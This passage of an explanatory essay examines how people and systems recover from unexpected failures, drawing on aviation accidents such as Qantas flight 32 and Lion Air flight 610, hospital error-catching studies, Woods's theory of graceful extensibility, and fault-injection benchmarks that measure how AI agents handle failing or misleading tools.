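If *q* is 1 in 100,000, there are ten dangerous malfunctions for each fatal accident. The machine is at least as safe as pilots if it fails on no more than 0.8 of those ten, so it has to handle 92%. If *q* is 1 in 1,000, it has to handle almost every malfunction. The two published percentages could therefore support either a strong case for keeping pilots or a fairly weak one, depending on the value of *q*, which no one knows.

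### Arrivals that leave the published route

At major airports, aircraft often arrive on a published route that sets their path, and their altitude and speed at each point. Stewart, Matthews and colleagues, in *Variables Influencing RNAV STAR Adherence*, studied how closely aircraft keep to these routes. Holbrook and colleagues report that, of the more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports in that study, only 12.4% fully complied, which meant staying within 300 feet of each altitude restriction and within one mile of the centre of the route.

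Seven flights in eight do not fully follow the procedure, which is the clearest measurement yet of the gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done. Some of the gap comes from the strict standard, which counts an aircraft as non-compliant if it missed one restriction by 400 feet, but the procedure still does not describe how people fly.

The figure doesn't show whether the departures helped. Flight tracks look much the same whether a crew left the route to avoid a thunderstorm, because a controller told it to, or because it programmed the computer badly. Stewart and colleagues found that departures from the vertical profile depended most on the size of the altitude restrictions, the steepness of the path and merging routes. Those are features of the procedure, so the way designers drew the routes probably explains some of the departures.

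Sarter and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Holbrook's team of incident reports that pilots and controllers sent to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. More than 40% of the reported departures from arrival routes were intentional, many of them to deal with traffic, runway changes or flaws in the procedure itself. Pilots also estimated that such adjustments were necessary on about half of the arrivals into Charlotte, North Carolina. But an intentional departure can still be a mistake, and because people choose what to report, the 40% may not hold for flights that nobody reported.

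Comparing accident rates also would not show whether leaving the route makes a flight safer or more dangerous. At the worldwide rate of 2 in 10 million, a sample of 10 million flights would contain about two fatal accidents, far too few for researchers to detect even a doubling or halving of the risk. They would need to count a more common sign of danger, such as aircraft coming too close to each other, and compare flights in similar weather and traffic.

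### Accidents that ended better than expected

Sarter and colleagues instead looked closely at a few cases. Besides reviewing 92 publications, they analysed 14 airline accidents and sorted the crews' actions into routine skill, the application of known rules, and solutions worked out on the spot. In many of these accidents, the crew adapted a checklist that did not quite fit. In some, the crew had no procedure at all, as on United Airlines Flight 232, which lost all its hydraulic controls in 1989. Of the 296 people on board, 185 survived.

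Sarter and colleagues chose accidents in which the crew had helped to produce a better outcome than might have been expected, so their report can't show how often crews succeed. They also deliberately left the crews' errors out of the analysis. Investigators found that the crew of Aloha Airlines Flight 243, which lost part of its cabin roof in 1988, had descended at high speed with the speedbrakes out, although the emergency checklist advised limiting speed when the structure might be damaged. The report mentions this finding but doesn't analyze it.

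They acknowledge that luck helped. The winds on Maui were unusually light when Flight 243 landed, and the hole was in the top of the fuselage, so the remaining structure was less likely to buckle.

A better test is to compare crews who faced a similar failure. Sarter and colleagues compare five accidents in which both engines stopped. The outcomes varied widely, which they attribute partly to what the crews did. With only five accidents, in different aircraft and places, the comparison can't separate skill from circumstances, but it does include crews who failed.

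### Nurses who catch errors

Researchers have counted recoveries directly in hospitals, and *Medication-related incidents at 19 hospitals*, a study of incident reports, collects several of these counts. In one, nurses intercepted errors up to 18 times per 1,000 patient-days (one patient in hospital for one day). Critical care nurses recovered between one error a week and two per eight-hour shift, depending on the study. Nurses in operating theatres recovered an average of 11 errors per operation.

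These figures are hard to reconcile. Suppose a critical care nurse works five shifts a week and looks after two patients at a time, and the ward runs three shifts a day. One recovery per nurse per week is then about 300 per 1,000 patient-days, and two per shift is about 3,000. The highest estimate is more than 160 times the 18 interceptions in the other count. Some of the difference must be due to the kind of ward, but much of it is probably due to what the researchers counted as an error and as a recovery.

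The harm that reaches patients is somewhat better documented. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive care units in India, cites a 2005 study that found 81 adverse events per 1,000 patient-days. Of these, 45% were preventable, or about 36 per 1,000 patient-days. Depending on which count of recoveries is used, nurses catch about 80, 8 or 0.5 errors for each preventable adverse event. The studies covered different hospitals and different kinds of error, so these ratios are not proper estimates and mainly show how much the answer depends on definitions.

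In the medication data from the 19 hospitals, most prescribing errors did not reach the patient, while most errors in giving the medicine did reach the patient but caused no harm. If a doctor prescribes the wrong dose, a nurse may notice, but usually nobody checks after the nurse. So the chance that a person's error is caught depends heavily on who comes next. If a hospital removed the nurse's check, more prescribing errors would reach patients even if doctors made no more of them than before.

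An error can cause no harm even if nobody caught it. In a review of more than 500,000 medication incidents in England and Wales, cited in the 19-hospital study, 83.3% caused no harm. *Patterns of Safety Incidents in a Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* analysed 198 reported incidents, of which 17 harmed a baby and 71 might have. In the other incidents, a nurse may have stepped in, or the mistake may have been too small to matter. Counting every harmless error as a recovery would overstate how often people prevent harm, just as counting every aircraft malfunction as a saved flight would.

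### What would have happened without the person?

None of these counts establishes what would have happened if the person had not acted or had not been there. When investigators attribute an accident to human error, they always judge that it would not have happened if the pilot had acted correctly, though they may be wrong. When a flight lands safely after a malfunction, usually nobody asks what would have happened without the pilot's actions.

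Airlines cannot remove pilots and watch the accident rate to learn how often pilots prevent or cause failures. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that in a system with one fatal accident per 10 million operations, a safety measure can take up to six years to show an effect in the accident statistics, and thousands of other things change in the meantime. Driverless cars can be compared more directly with human drivers because they share the same streets, but airlines have no equivalent comparison because they do not fly passengers without pilots.

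Researchers can study what pilots contribute by removing some of them from the crew in a simulator. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a baseline study by NASA and the FAA that compared three crew configurations to "quantify the human pilot contribution to current-day flight operations". Sarter and colleagues summarise experiments of this kind, in which pilots flew with a full crew of two, with one pilot resting, or alone. After something went wrong, pilots in the smaller crews took longer to start the correct checklist. Radio calls from air traffic control also significantly interrupted a lone pilot's checklists.

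The simulator studies also recorded failures of coordination between pilots. In one case, a pilot came back from a rest during an emergency, and the pilot who had been flying did not say which checklist items were done. The returning pilot wrongly assumed that some were complete. In a 2014 experiment that put the two pilots in separate rooms with a voice link, their performance hardly changed, although they preferred to sit together.

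These experiments measure what a second pilot adds to a first, but provide much less evidence of what any pilot adds to a machine. The researchers choose which failures to simulate, so the results also depend on how hard and how familiar those failures are.

Ordinary flights also allow a rough comparison, because some crews pay closer attention than others. Slides by NASA's *Flight Path Monitoring* project report observations from more than 14,000 flights at a major US airline. Crews mismanaged two to three times as many errors on flights with poor or marginal monitoring as on flights with outstanding monitoring. This fits the idea that attentive people catch problems, but difficult flights may explain part of the difference, since they make monitoring harder and also produce more errors.

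### Why successful recoveries go unrecorded

Better records would help answer these questions, but reporting systems mostly collect information about what went wrong. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives nearly 2,000 reports a week. Its forms have 14 categories for the type of anomaly, 17 for the main problem and 16 for contributing problems, but only four for how air traffic control responded. Holbrook and colleagues asked their twelve controllers to suggest more responses, and they got 16, including "anticipated potential problem" and "corrected read-back", which means noticing that a pilot has repeated an instruction wrongly.

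All twelve controllers had filed incident reports, but none had used one to describe in detail what they had done well. They said adapting to routine trouble was "what they get paid to do". They also said colleagues would be reluctant to report a success unless it was extraordinary, such as talking a novice pilot down through cloud. A count based on voluntary reports of success would therefore miss most of the everyday adjustments that Safety-II is about.

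Trained observers can record some of the actions people take to prevent failures. Air traffic services in the United Kingdom and Ireland use a survey in which observers note what controllers do to keep a situation from becoming dangerous, including how they scan their displays and how carefully they listen. The survey covers only five areas of the work.

Deciding what to record as a success is also difficult. Existing lists of good behaviour include rejecting a take-off, but Holbrook and colleagues point out that this is safer only in some circumstances. A crew can take a foolish risk and land safely, or do everything right and still crash, so people will learn some wrong lessons from a reporting system that labels an action good because the flight ended well.

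### Where standardisation reduced harm

Some of the clearest safety gains came from making work less variable. The FAA working group reports a significant reduction in the risk of crews unknowingly flying a working aircraft into the ground. It credits compulsory terrain warning systems and approach procedures that guide the aircraft vertically as well as sideways. The group also says that strictly following detailed procedures helps crews avoid and detect errors when they program the navigation system. In hospitals, the Michigan project that cut catheter infections relied partly on a checklist.

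Crews often depart from such procedures, and not always for good reasons. The NASA slides cite a 2010 study by Key Dismukes and Ben Berman in which observers found between 1 and 19 departures from checklist and monitoring procedures on each flight. Its title describes these procedures as "crucial defenses" that sometimes fail. Skipping a checklist item may be a sensible adjustment on a busy approach, but it may equally be a lapse that the next item was supposed to catch.

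Like the Michigan checklist, the aviation measures are evidence against the claim that constraint inevitably damages results. But several of them work through people, so they don't show that people are an unimportant source of recovery. A terrain warning alerts pilots to a danger they have missed in time to climb away, and a checklist gives a nurse a reason to stop a doctor who has skipped a step. The FAA working group emphasized strict procedures, but it also recommended guidance for crews on malfunctions that have no procedure.

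## What do people do when a situation falls outside the plan?

Researchers have to follow individual events closely to learn how people recover, because counting recoveries does not explain it. In *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning*, a study for the FAA, Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023) examined 20 incident reports from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System and five accident investigations. They treated each crew's response as a sequence of decisions, without marking single actions right or wrong.

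In most of the 20 incidents, the pilots found the right checklist and followed it. Even so, about half the crews had trouble working out what was wrong, and nearly all failed to fix the fault in the air, so recovering usually meant landing safely with the fault still present. One crew had a low fuel pressure warning with 22,000 pounds of fuel on board, along with several other indications that made no sense together. Neither their handbook nor the airline's maintenance staff had a solution, so the crew turned back and landed.

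Voluntary reports help to show what a recovery consists of, though not how often crews succeed. People notice that their understanding of the situation is wrong and form a new one. They decide which goal to give up, find other ways to do what they still need to do, get help, and keep something in reserve for whatever happens next. They often go back to an earlier step or work on several at once.

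### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, a Qantas Airbus A380 took off from Singapore. About four minutes later, as it climbed through 7,000 feet, the crew heard two loud bangs. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found in *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) that an oil pipe in one of the four engines had cracked because its wall was too thin in one place. The leaking oil caught fire, and a turbine disc broke loose and burst.

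Fragments of the disc tore into the left wing and the belly and cut the wiring there. The crew lost the use of one of the two hydraulic systems, automatic thrust control, the slats on the front of the wings and some of the brakes. They could not jettison fuel and could move little of it between tanks.

Five pilots were in the cockpit because one was assessing the captain and another was assessing the assessor. Each had flown more than 8,000 hours. Chandra and colleagues reconstruct what they did from the ATSB report and from a book by the captain, Richard de Crespigny.

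### Noticing and checking

After the bangs, the captain pressed a button to hold the aircraft's altitude, a technique he had learned from another pilot after an engine failure in 2001. He expected the automatic thrust control to reduce power as the aircraft levelled off. When the speed kept increasing, he realised that the thrust control had failed and pulled the levers back by hand. He noticed this second failure quickly because he had predicted what the aircraft would do.

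The electronic centralised aircraft monitor (ECAM) then showed the crew many fault messages, each with a procedure, starting with the most urgent. The pilots spent about 50 minutes on these procedures. New messages kept interrupting old ones, and some faults came back after the crew had dealt with them. The captain recalled about 100 faults and checklists in the first hour.

The pilots doubted the warnings about the yellow hydraulic system because the damage was on the left side of the aircraft, where the green system was. After discussing it, they decided to follow the procedures anyway. Airbus later found that the warnings were valid.

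They also doubted instructions to transfer fuel, including some that would have moved it towards the damaged wing. This time they refused, because they didn't know whether the fuel system was intact. The investigation found that one of these transfers would have lost about half the fuel in the tail's trim tank.

Distrusting the machine was therefore right in one case and wrong in the other. In both cases, it helped that the pilots compared the messages with each system's display and discussed the problem before acting. They would have lost fuel if they had believed every message, and skipped procedures they needed if they had stopped believing the messages altogether.

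### Forming a new picture

As the list of faults grew, the captain stopped trying to track every failure and asked what still worked. He thought of the A380 as a small Cessna that the crew could build from the remaining parts, with just enough fuel supply, flight controls, brakes, landing gear and electricity to fly and land.

The crew also looked for information outside ECAM. The second officer went into the cabin to inspect the damage. A Qantas pilot travelling as a passenger pointed out the tail camera picture on the entertainment system, which showed fuel leaking from the left wing. When a message indicated that the aircraft's centre of gravity was outside the limits for landing, one of the pilots checked the limits in the manual, and the crew concluded that it was within them.

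The crew never learned the full extent of the damage during the flight, and they didn't need to. Another accident in the study shows even more clearly that a crew can recover without diagnosing the problem. In 2008, false sensor data and a software flaw made a Qantas A330 suddenly pitch down twice. The captain could not work out why, but he noticed that the first officer's displays and the standby instruments were correct, and he used them to fly the aircraft to a safe landing.

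### Deciding what to give up

The A380's crew considered returning to Singapore at once, climbing, or staying at the same height near the airport. The captain considered climbing so they could glide back if the other engines failed, but the other pilots objected that a climb was too risky with damaged engines. They decided to stay at the same height, delaying the landing to give themselves time to learn how the aircraft would behave. This was reasonable only while the aircraft remained controllable and had plenty of fuel, so they kept reviewing the decision.

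After landing, the crew faced another such choice. One engine would not shut down and fuel was leaking, so there was reason to get the passengers out quickly. But an emergency evacuation can injure people, and the ground around the aircraft was potentially dangerous. The crew kept everyone on board for about 50 minutes and then let them leave by stairs. The ATSB judged that this was probably the safest option.

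Sometimes people have to choose before they can learn more. In 2009, US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of birds after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost thrust in both engines about 2,800 feet above the ground. The captain landed on the Hudson River, and everyone survived. In later simulations, pilots who already knew what would happen and turned back immediately reached a runway. When investigators added a 35-second delay for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, the attempt failed. The captain had to give up the aircraft without knowing whether he could save it, because he would soon lose the option of landing on the river.

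### Finding other means

The A380's crew used a program to calculate how much runway they needed, but it gave no result. It applied a safety allowance for each of the nine failed systems they had entered, and together these made the landing distance longer than the runway. The pilots ran the calculation again with the aircraft's actual weight instead of its maximum landing weight. The program then showed that they could stop with 100 metres to spare.

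The crew also had to find out whether the aircraft would remain controllable at landing speed. They could not see the flight controls from the cockpit, so they manoeuvred the aircraft and watched a display of how far each control moved. They repeated this as they configured the aircraft for landing. The captain had learned such checks in the air force, and he said no Airbus or Qantas manual mentioned them. Testing at a safe height gave the crew room to correct any problem they found.

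After landing, only one radio worked, so the pilots used their mobile phones to ask the airline for help in stopping the engine.

### Getting help and keeping a reserve

The extra pilots did the landing calculations and inspected the damage while the captain flew. Air traffic control gave the aircraft a holding area near the airport, and the cabin crew prepared for a possible evacuation. But the pilots were so busy that they missed some of the help available. When the cabin crew tried to reach them on the emergency line, the pilots mistook the sound for another ECAM warning and cancelled it. They acknowledged a message from the airline about the failures but had no time to answer it.

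The two assessors made the work easier, but according to the ATSB, the usual crew would probably have landed just as safely without them. The crew might have stayed in the air longer or dropped some less important tasks.

The crew also prepared for more trouble. They stayed close to the airport, checked the fuel repeatedly, warned the cabin crew that the aircraft might run off the end of the runway, and asked for emergency services to be ready. During the approach, the autopilot disconnected twice, and after the second time the captain flew by hand. He increased thrust in response to two low-speed warnings. The aircraft landed an hour and 50 minutes after the engine failure, and nobody was hurt.

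This account is less reliable on the pilots' reasoning than on the damage. The cockpit recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and during the long wait on the ground it recorded over the first part of the emergency. Investigators had to reconstruct that part partly from the pilots' memories.

The pilots of Flight 32 followed prescribed procedures for most of the faults and used their own judgement where the procedures did not fit. The ATSB concluded that the crew had followed standard procedures and that the aircraft was still capable of landing safely.

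### The same fault on two flights

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed about 11 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing everyone on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which air meets the aircraft, was wrong by 21 degrees. The false reading set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column. It also triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so it repeatedly pushed the nose down even though the aircraft was not about to stall.

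The same aircraft, with the same faulty sensor, had made the previous flight, Lion Air 43, from Denpasar to Jakarta, and that crew recovered. Because the fault was the same, we can learn more about what was missing on flight 610 by comparing it with flight 43 than with the A380, whose crew had far more time.

| What the crew needed to do | Flight 43 | Flight 610 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the false readings | The captain compared both sets of instruments and decided that his own were wrong. | Neither pilot appears to have noticed that the two sides differed. |
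| Form a new picture | The crew eventually recognised that the stabiliser was moving without their command. | The crew worked on the checklist for unreliable airspeed and did not identify the stabiliser problem. |
| Find other means | They switched off the electric trim, which moves the stabiliser, and turned it with a hand wheel. | They extended the flaps for a time, which should have stopped MCAS, but later retracted them. |
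| Share the work | The captain handed over the flying before he checked the instruments. | The captain handed over near the end without explaining how he had been holding the nose up. |

The first officer on flight 610 could not remember the first steps of the airspeed checklist and took more than two minutes to find it. He then read it aloud between calls from air traffic control. He also asked the controller for the aircraft's altitude, hoping for an independent reading, but the radar display showed only the data the aircraft was sending.

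The crew of flight 43 had information that the crew of flight 610 lacked, so it would be unfair to conclude that flight 43 simply had better pilots. Flight 43's captain had discussed the aircraft with an engineer before departure, and mechanics had just replaced the left sensor, so he had some reason to suspect his instruments. The crew of flight 610 had received no training on MCAS, and an alert that should have warned them that the two sensors disagreed did not work. Most of the nine contributing factors in the official investigation concern the design of the aircraft, the faulty sensor and missing information, and only the last concerns how the crew handled the emergency.

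Flight 43's recovery was also less complete than it seems. The captain flew on to Jakarta with the stall warning still active, which investigators called highly unusual. After landing, the crew reported some of the faults but did not mention the stall warning or that they had switched off the electric trim. Maintenance staff and the next crew therefore did not know about either one, and the next crew had to find the solution again for themselves.

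Chandra and colleagues suggest that experience affected the outcomes of the five accidents they studied, since the crews in the three without deaths had flown more. But those crews were probably also native English speakers, and two of the three had more time to respond. The researchers call such conclusions "somewhat speculative", which seems right because there were only five accidents and the FAA had picked them as examples.

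### Graceful extensibility

Woods set out a general account of what happens at the edge of a plan in his theory of graceful extensibility (2018). It covers anything that adapts, from one pilot to a whole airline, and the theory calls each of these a unit. Four of its claims matter most here:

- Every unit has a finite capacity to adapt.
- Events will keep occurring that lie outside what a unit is prepared for.
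- Every unit therefore risks saturation.
- No unit can manage this risk entirely alone, so units need to extend one another's capacity.

An invented example shows why the approach to saturation can be so sudden. Suppose a crew can deal with an average of *c* = 6 problems an hour, and *a* new problems arrive each hour. If problems arrive at random and the time each one takes also varies at random, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from a problem's arrival to its solution:

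*T* = 1 / (*c* − *a*) hours.

The average is 20 minutes with three problems an hour, an hour with five, and 200 minutes with 5.7. At six or more, the backlog grows without limit. Going from three to five adds 40 minutes, but the next 0.7 adds 140. A manager who sees the crew coping well at five might easily assume it could cope with six.

Help from another crew can greatly reduce the average time per problem. Suppose a neighbouring crew has the same capacity but only three problems an hour, and lends a third of its capacity to the crew that has 5.7. The first crew can now handle eight problems an hour, so its average time falls from 200 minutes to about 26. The second crew's average rises from 20 minutes to 60. The average over all problems falls from about 138 minutes to 38.

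This improvement leaves the second crew with fewer resources, which is why Woods emphasises reciprocity. By this he means that a unit gives up some of its limited resources now and trusts the other to help it later. If an organisation judges each unit only on its own performance, the second crew has good reason to refuse to help.

Unlike in the example, help usually takes time to work and effort to organise. The captain of flight 610 asked for an engineer who was travelling in the cabin, and somebody came into the cockpit, but this had no clear effect. A helper who arrives in the last few minutes must first find out what is happening, and the people who could explain it have no time to do so.

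The claim that capacity is finite is hard to dispute, but it predicts little by itself, because an observer can say after any collapse that the system was saturated. To test the theory, researchers would have to estimate a unit's capacity beforehand and then check whether performance breaks down near that point. They could, for instance, measure how many simultaneous faults a crew can handle in a simulator. The claim that units need each other is stronger in some cases than in others. On flight 32, the ordinary crew probably had enough capacity and time to manage without the additional pilots.

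### Three ways that adaptation fails

Woods and Matthieu Branlat described three patterns in which adaptive systems break down (2011). In the first, which Woods calls decompensation, a system exhausts its capacity as disturbances grow faster than it can respond. Successful compensation can hide how little capacity is left. The flight recorder from flight 610 shows at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots. For most of the flight, the captain compensated for MCAS well enough to keep the aircraft in the air. The first officer took over for the last minute and could not keep this up.

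In the second pattern, people work at cross-purposes. Each does something that makes sense in their own role, but together they make matters worse. After flight 610's crew reported a flight control problem, the controller gave them eight instructions to change heading. Under the local rules, such a problem did not count as an emergency, and the pilots had not declared one or objected to the turns. The controller was doing his ordinary job, but the turns added work for a crew that already had too much.

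Woods thinks that organisations should let the people closest to events take the initiative, but he warns that their efforts can fragment without guidance. The five pilots on flight 32 had different ideas, and discussing their options before acting kept them from working against each other.

The third pattern is continuing to do what used to work after conditions have changed. In March 2019, another faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also a Boeing 737 MAX. The crew tried four times to engage the autopilot, which is normally a sensible way to reduce workload but was not the right response to this failure. The plane crashed after about five minutes, killing everyone on board.

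Ethiopian investigators suggested that the crew might have misread a directive issued after the Lion Air crash and thought the autopilot would prevent MCAS from activating. The US National Transportation Safety Board replied that the directive clearly instructed pilots to switch off the electric trim whether or not the autopilot was on. If the Board was right, the crew needed to change what they were doing, and the directive already contained the instructions for it.

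Woods argues that managers often blame a surprise on people departing from the rules and then demand stricter compliance, which leaves less room to adapt next time. That can happen, and it would be a case of holding on to an outdated response. But sometimes people fail to carry out a procedure that would have helped, so an investigator has to find out whether the procedure fitted the situation before deciding which explanation is right.

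### Keeping a website running

People who run large websites face unexpected failures much more often than pilots do, because their companies change the software constantly. Woods reports that outages and near outages are common even at the best companies. He calls the work of dealing with them SNAFU catching, after the American soldiers' acronym for "situation normal, all fouled up".

Woods's *STELLA* report (2017) came out of a workshop on this work, where about 20 experts from different companies analysed incidents from their own operations and the postmortems, the reviews engineers write after an outage. Woods and Cook (2017) previewed the report in a talk called *Above the line, below the line*. The line separates the engineers and their screens from the running software. The engineers can't observe the software directly, so they have to infer what it is doing from graphs, logs and error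 messages, much as the A380's pilots had to infer the state of controls they couldn't see.

In an invented example, a company has 200 web servers and needs 140 of them to handle its customers. An automatic tool installs a security update on ten servers every five minutes, but a mistake in the update stops each server from restarting. Customers notice nothing for the first 30 minutes because the remaining servers take over the work. By then only 140 are left, and the website begins to fail when the tool updates the next ten.

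Suppose an engineer notices after 20 minutes that the working servers are unusually busy. She first guesses that more customers have arrived, but the number of visitors hasn't changed. She then finds that 40 servers are down and that all of them have just received the update. She stops the update tool with 160 servers still running, putting off the security fix to keep the website working. She also switches off the product recommendations, which reduces the number of servers the site needs to 110 and leaves the company with 50 to spare instead of 20.

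She and her colleagues could also have made things worse. If she had restarted the servers, as she usually did, they would have failed again because the faulty update was still on them. If a colleague had reinstalled the old software without telling her while the tool was still running, the tool might have put the update back. Bringing all 40 servers back at once could have overloaded the database with a sudden rush of connections, so they needed to talk to the people who ran it.

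The customers would never know about any of this. A company that reviews only the incidents that cost it money would probably not write a postmortem, even though the engineer had just found a serious weakness in the update tool. Woods recommends studying surprises that people handled well, and he cites the *STELLA* report to support his view that this helps an organisation correct its understanding of its systems. Such a review after flight 43 might have warned the next crew. The workshop's incidents can show how engineers adapt, but not how often they succeed, because the participants were experts discussing cases from their own companies.

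### The abilities that recovery requires

These cases suggest a list of abilities that can be looked for in a person, a team or a machine:

1. Notice when events contradict expectations, and use an independent source to check what is wrong.
2. Form a usable picture of what still works, even if the cause remains unknown.
3. Decide which goal to give up while the more important ones are still within reach.
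4. Find another way to do a necessary task, and test it while a failure would still be reversible.
5. Ask for help early enough for it to be useful, tell the helper what they need to know, and help others when they are overloaded.
6. Keep time, resources and options in reserve, and recognise when they are running out.
7. Stop a response that no longer works.
8. Report what happened, including the workarounds, to whoever takes over next.

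## Do AI agents recover from surprises in tests?

Researchers can test AI agents for several of these abilities by fault injection, which means breaking something on purpose and recording what the agent does. They give the agent a task and tools, such as programs that look up a price or send an email. Software between the agent and the tools sometimes returns an error message or false data instead of the correct result.

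The agent can sensibly call the tool again in case the fault was temporary, switch to another tool that does the same job, or stop and tell the user which step failed. Always retrying works well for temporary faults but wastes effort on permanent ones, so the agent has to work out which kind it is facing.

Because the researchers control the fault, they can run the same agent on the same task with and without it, a comparison that aviation records don't allow.

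### Four kinds of failure

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, present a test called ToolMaze. It has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools for work such as booking travel, shopping and office administration. In 100 of the tasks there is only one route to the goal, and the other 300 offer an alternative for at least one step. Zhu and colleagues ran every task without a fault and then with each of four kinds of failure:

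| | Passing: affects only the first call | Permanent: affects every call |
|---|---|---|
| Open: the tool returns an error message | "Service Temporarily Unavailable". The agent should call again. | "Tool Permanently Removed". The agent should switch tools, or stop if there is no alternative. |
| Hidden: the tool returns false data in the usual format | Weather for Tokyo when the agent asked about Beijing. The agent should notice and ask again. | The same sort of false data every time. The agent should notice, then switch or stop. |

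If several tools could do a step, the fault affects whichever one the agent tries first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck. For the hidden failures, Zhu and colleagues had a language model write the false data and told it to make the mistake obvious to a human or AI reader. Some replies confirm a booking but give no booking number, and others report ten items but include an empty list.

The simplest measure is the share of tasks that end in success, which includes stopping properly when no route is left. The recovery rate is narrower:

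recovery rate = runs in which the agent responded to the fault in a workable way / runs in which it met the fault.

Suppose an agent goes wrong before it reaches the fault in 20 of 100 tasks. It meets the fault in the other 80 and deals with it in 40, but it later fails ten of those 40 because of an unrelated mistake. Its recovery rate is 50% (40 of 80), and its success rate is 30% (30 of 100). A third measure, recovery cost, is 1 − *c*\*/*c* for a successful run, where *c* is the number of tool calls from the fault to the end and *c*\* is the smallest number that would have been enough. A successful run that uses eight calls when four would have been enough has a recovery cost of 0.5, and a failed run has a recovery cost of 1.

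The success rates for two of the nine models were:

| Success rate (%) | No fault | Open, passing | Open, permanent | Hidden, passing | Hidden, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 49 | 27 | 5.75 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76.25 | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.75 | 25.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25 | 59.75 | 30 | 6.75 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 68.75 | 65.25 | 42.5 | 43.25 | 34 |

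An agent can recover from a visible, temporary failure by repeating the same call, but such failures lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate by 28 percentage points when it had not been warned. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate fell by less than two points on the same failures, so current models are clearly able to retry. Hidden failures lowered success rates much more for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in about one task in seventeen, because agents tend to accept the false data and use it in the next step.

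Part of this is due to the instructions. The standard prompt tells the agent to complete every part of the task and never mentions stopping. It also forbids the agent to replace a tool's result with its own knowledge. An agent that takes that rule literally has some reason to accept a tool result that puts Beijing in the wrong time zone. In the 100 tasks with only one route, where the right response to a permanent failure is to stop and report it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed six when the failure was open and three when it was hidden. These results show how the model behaves when it is told to finish, as many companies would probably tell it to, but they may understate its judgement.

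### What a warning changes

The rows marked "warned" show results when Zhu and colleagues warned the models that tools may fail or return unexpected data. With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did almost as well on visible, temporary failures as it did with no fault. Its success on hidden failures rose from about 6% to more than 25%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved even more. The warning raised the combined score of each of the nine models by 1 to 21 points.

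A few lines of text can't have taught the models much, so they must already have been able to handle many of these faults, but they did not treat the tools as unreliable until told to. Besides the warning, the added text includes instructions to check that each reply is complete and reasonable, a note that other combinations of tools may work, and guidance on when to stop. These results don't show how much of the gain came from the warning and how much from the advice. Testing a version with only the words "tools may fail" would help to separate the two effects.

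The warning also makes the test measure robustness more than resilience. A warned agent knows roughly what may happen and what to do about it, so the failure is no longer unforeseen. Testing the agent without a warning comes closer to measuring how it handles surprise, although the model's training may have included many error messages.

People can benefit from a warning too, as the captain of Lion Air flight 43 may have from his talk with an engineer. Pilots learn in training that instruments fail, which serves as a lasting warning. Comparing an experienced pilot with an agent that has had no such preparation would be unfair, and a company can easily add a paragraph of warning to its agents' instructions.

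Even so, the models' lack of suspicion was only part of the problem. On average, the warned models recovered from 81% of open, temporary failures, but from only 38% of open, permanent ones, 28% of hidden, temporary ones and 18% of hidden, permanent ones.

An agent that is too suspicious may doubt good data, as the crew of Qantas flight 32 doubted valid warnings about the hydraulics. It may then abandon tasks it could have finished. Zhu and colleagues do not make clear whether they also warned agents in runs without a fault. If they did, the warning did little harm, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 still succeeded in 76.25% of those runs.

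### Does recovery improve with size?

Zhu and colleagues also claim that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly with model scale than basic task success. They plotted the scores of six open-weight models, which anyone can download, against the number of parameters, the values set during training. For each tenfold increase in parameters, the fitted lines rise by 17.85 points for success without faults and 4.88 points for recovery rate, a ratio of 3.66. If this held generally, simply building larger models would give developers agents that do more work but are not much better at noticing when it goes wrong.

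Six models are very few for such a claim, and they come from four developers whose training methods differ. The one fairly clean comparison of size is between two versions of Qwen3.5, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. Without faults, the smaller succeeded in 41.5% of tasks and the larger in 42%. Without the warning, their average recovery rates were 29.5% and 29.6%. Size made almost no difference to either measure here, so the slopes must come largely from differences between developers' models, which differ in many ways besides size.

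There is better support for the more modest claim that recovery is partly separate from ordinary competence. GLM-5.1 beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro by six points without faults but lost to it by eight when failures were explicit and temporary. Someone choosing between them by ordinary success rate would have picked the agent that copes worse with an unreliable service.

### Frequent faults

*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added faults to existing tests in which agents serve customers or work through long sequences of tool calls. Six of the nine kinds of fault are open, such as timeouts and rejected credentials, and three are hidden (partial, outdated or false data). The study tested seven models on ten groups of tasks, and the success rate fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by as much as 46.7 points. In the remaining combination it rose by six points, but that group had only 50 tasks,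 so the rise could be due to chance.

The size of the drop depends on how often faults occur, and Chen and colleagues deliberately made the main test severe. Each tool call had a 40% chance of a fault, up to five faults per task, and few companies would keep using a service that unreliable. A task that takes twelve calls has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.6¹²) of at least one fault.

They also tried milder settings with Qwen3-4B, the smallest model they tested, on 402 retail tasks:

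| Chance of a fault per call | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 53.2% |
| 10% | 49.0% |
| 20% | 35.3% |
| 40% | 21.6% |

Without faults, the model succeeded on about 64% of tasks. A 5% chance of a fault on each call lowered that rate by around 11 points. Even a small fault rate matters in long tasks, because at 5% per call, 46% of tasks with twelve calls contain a fault.

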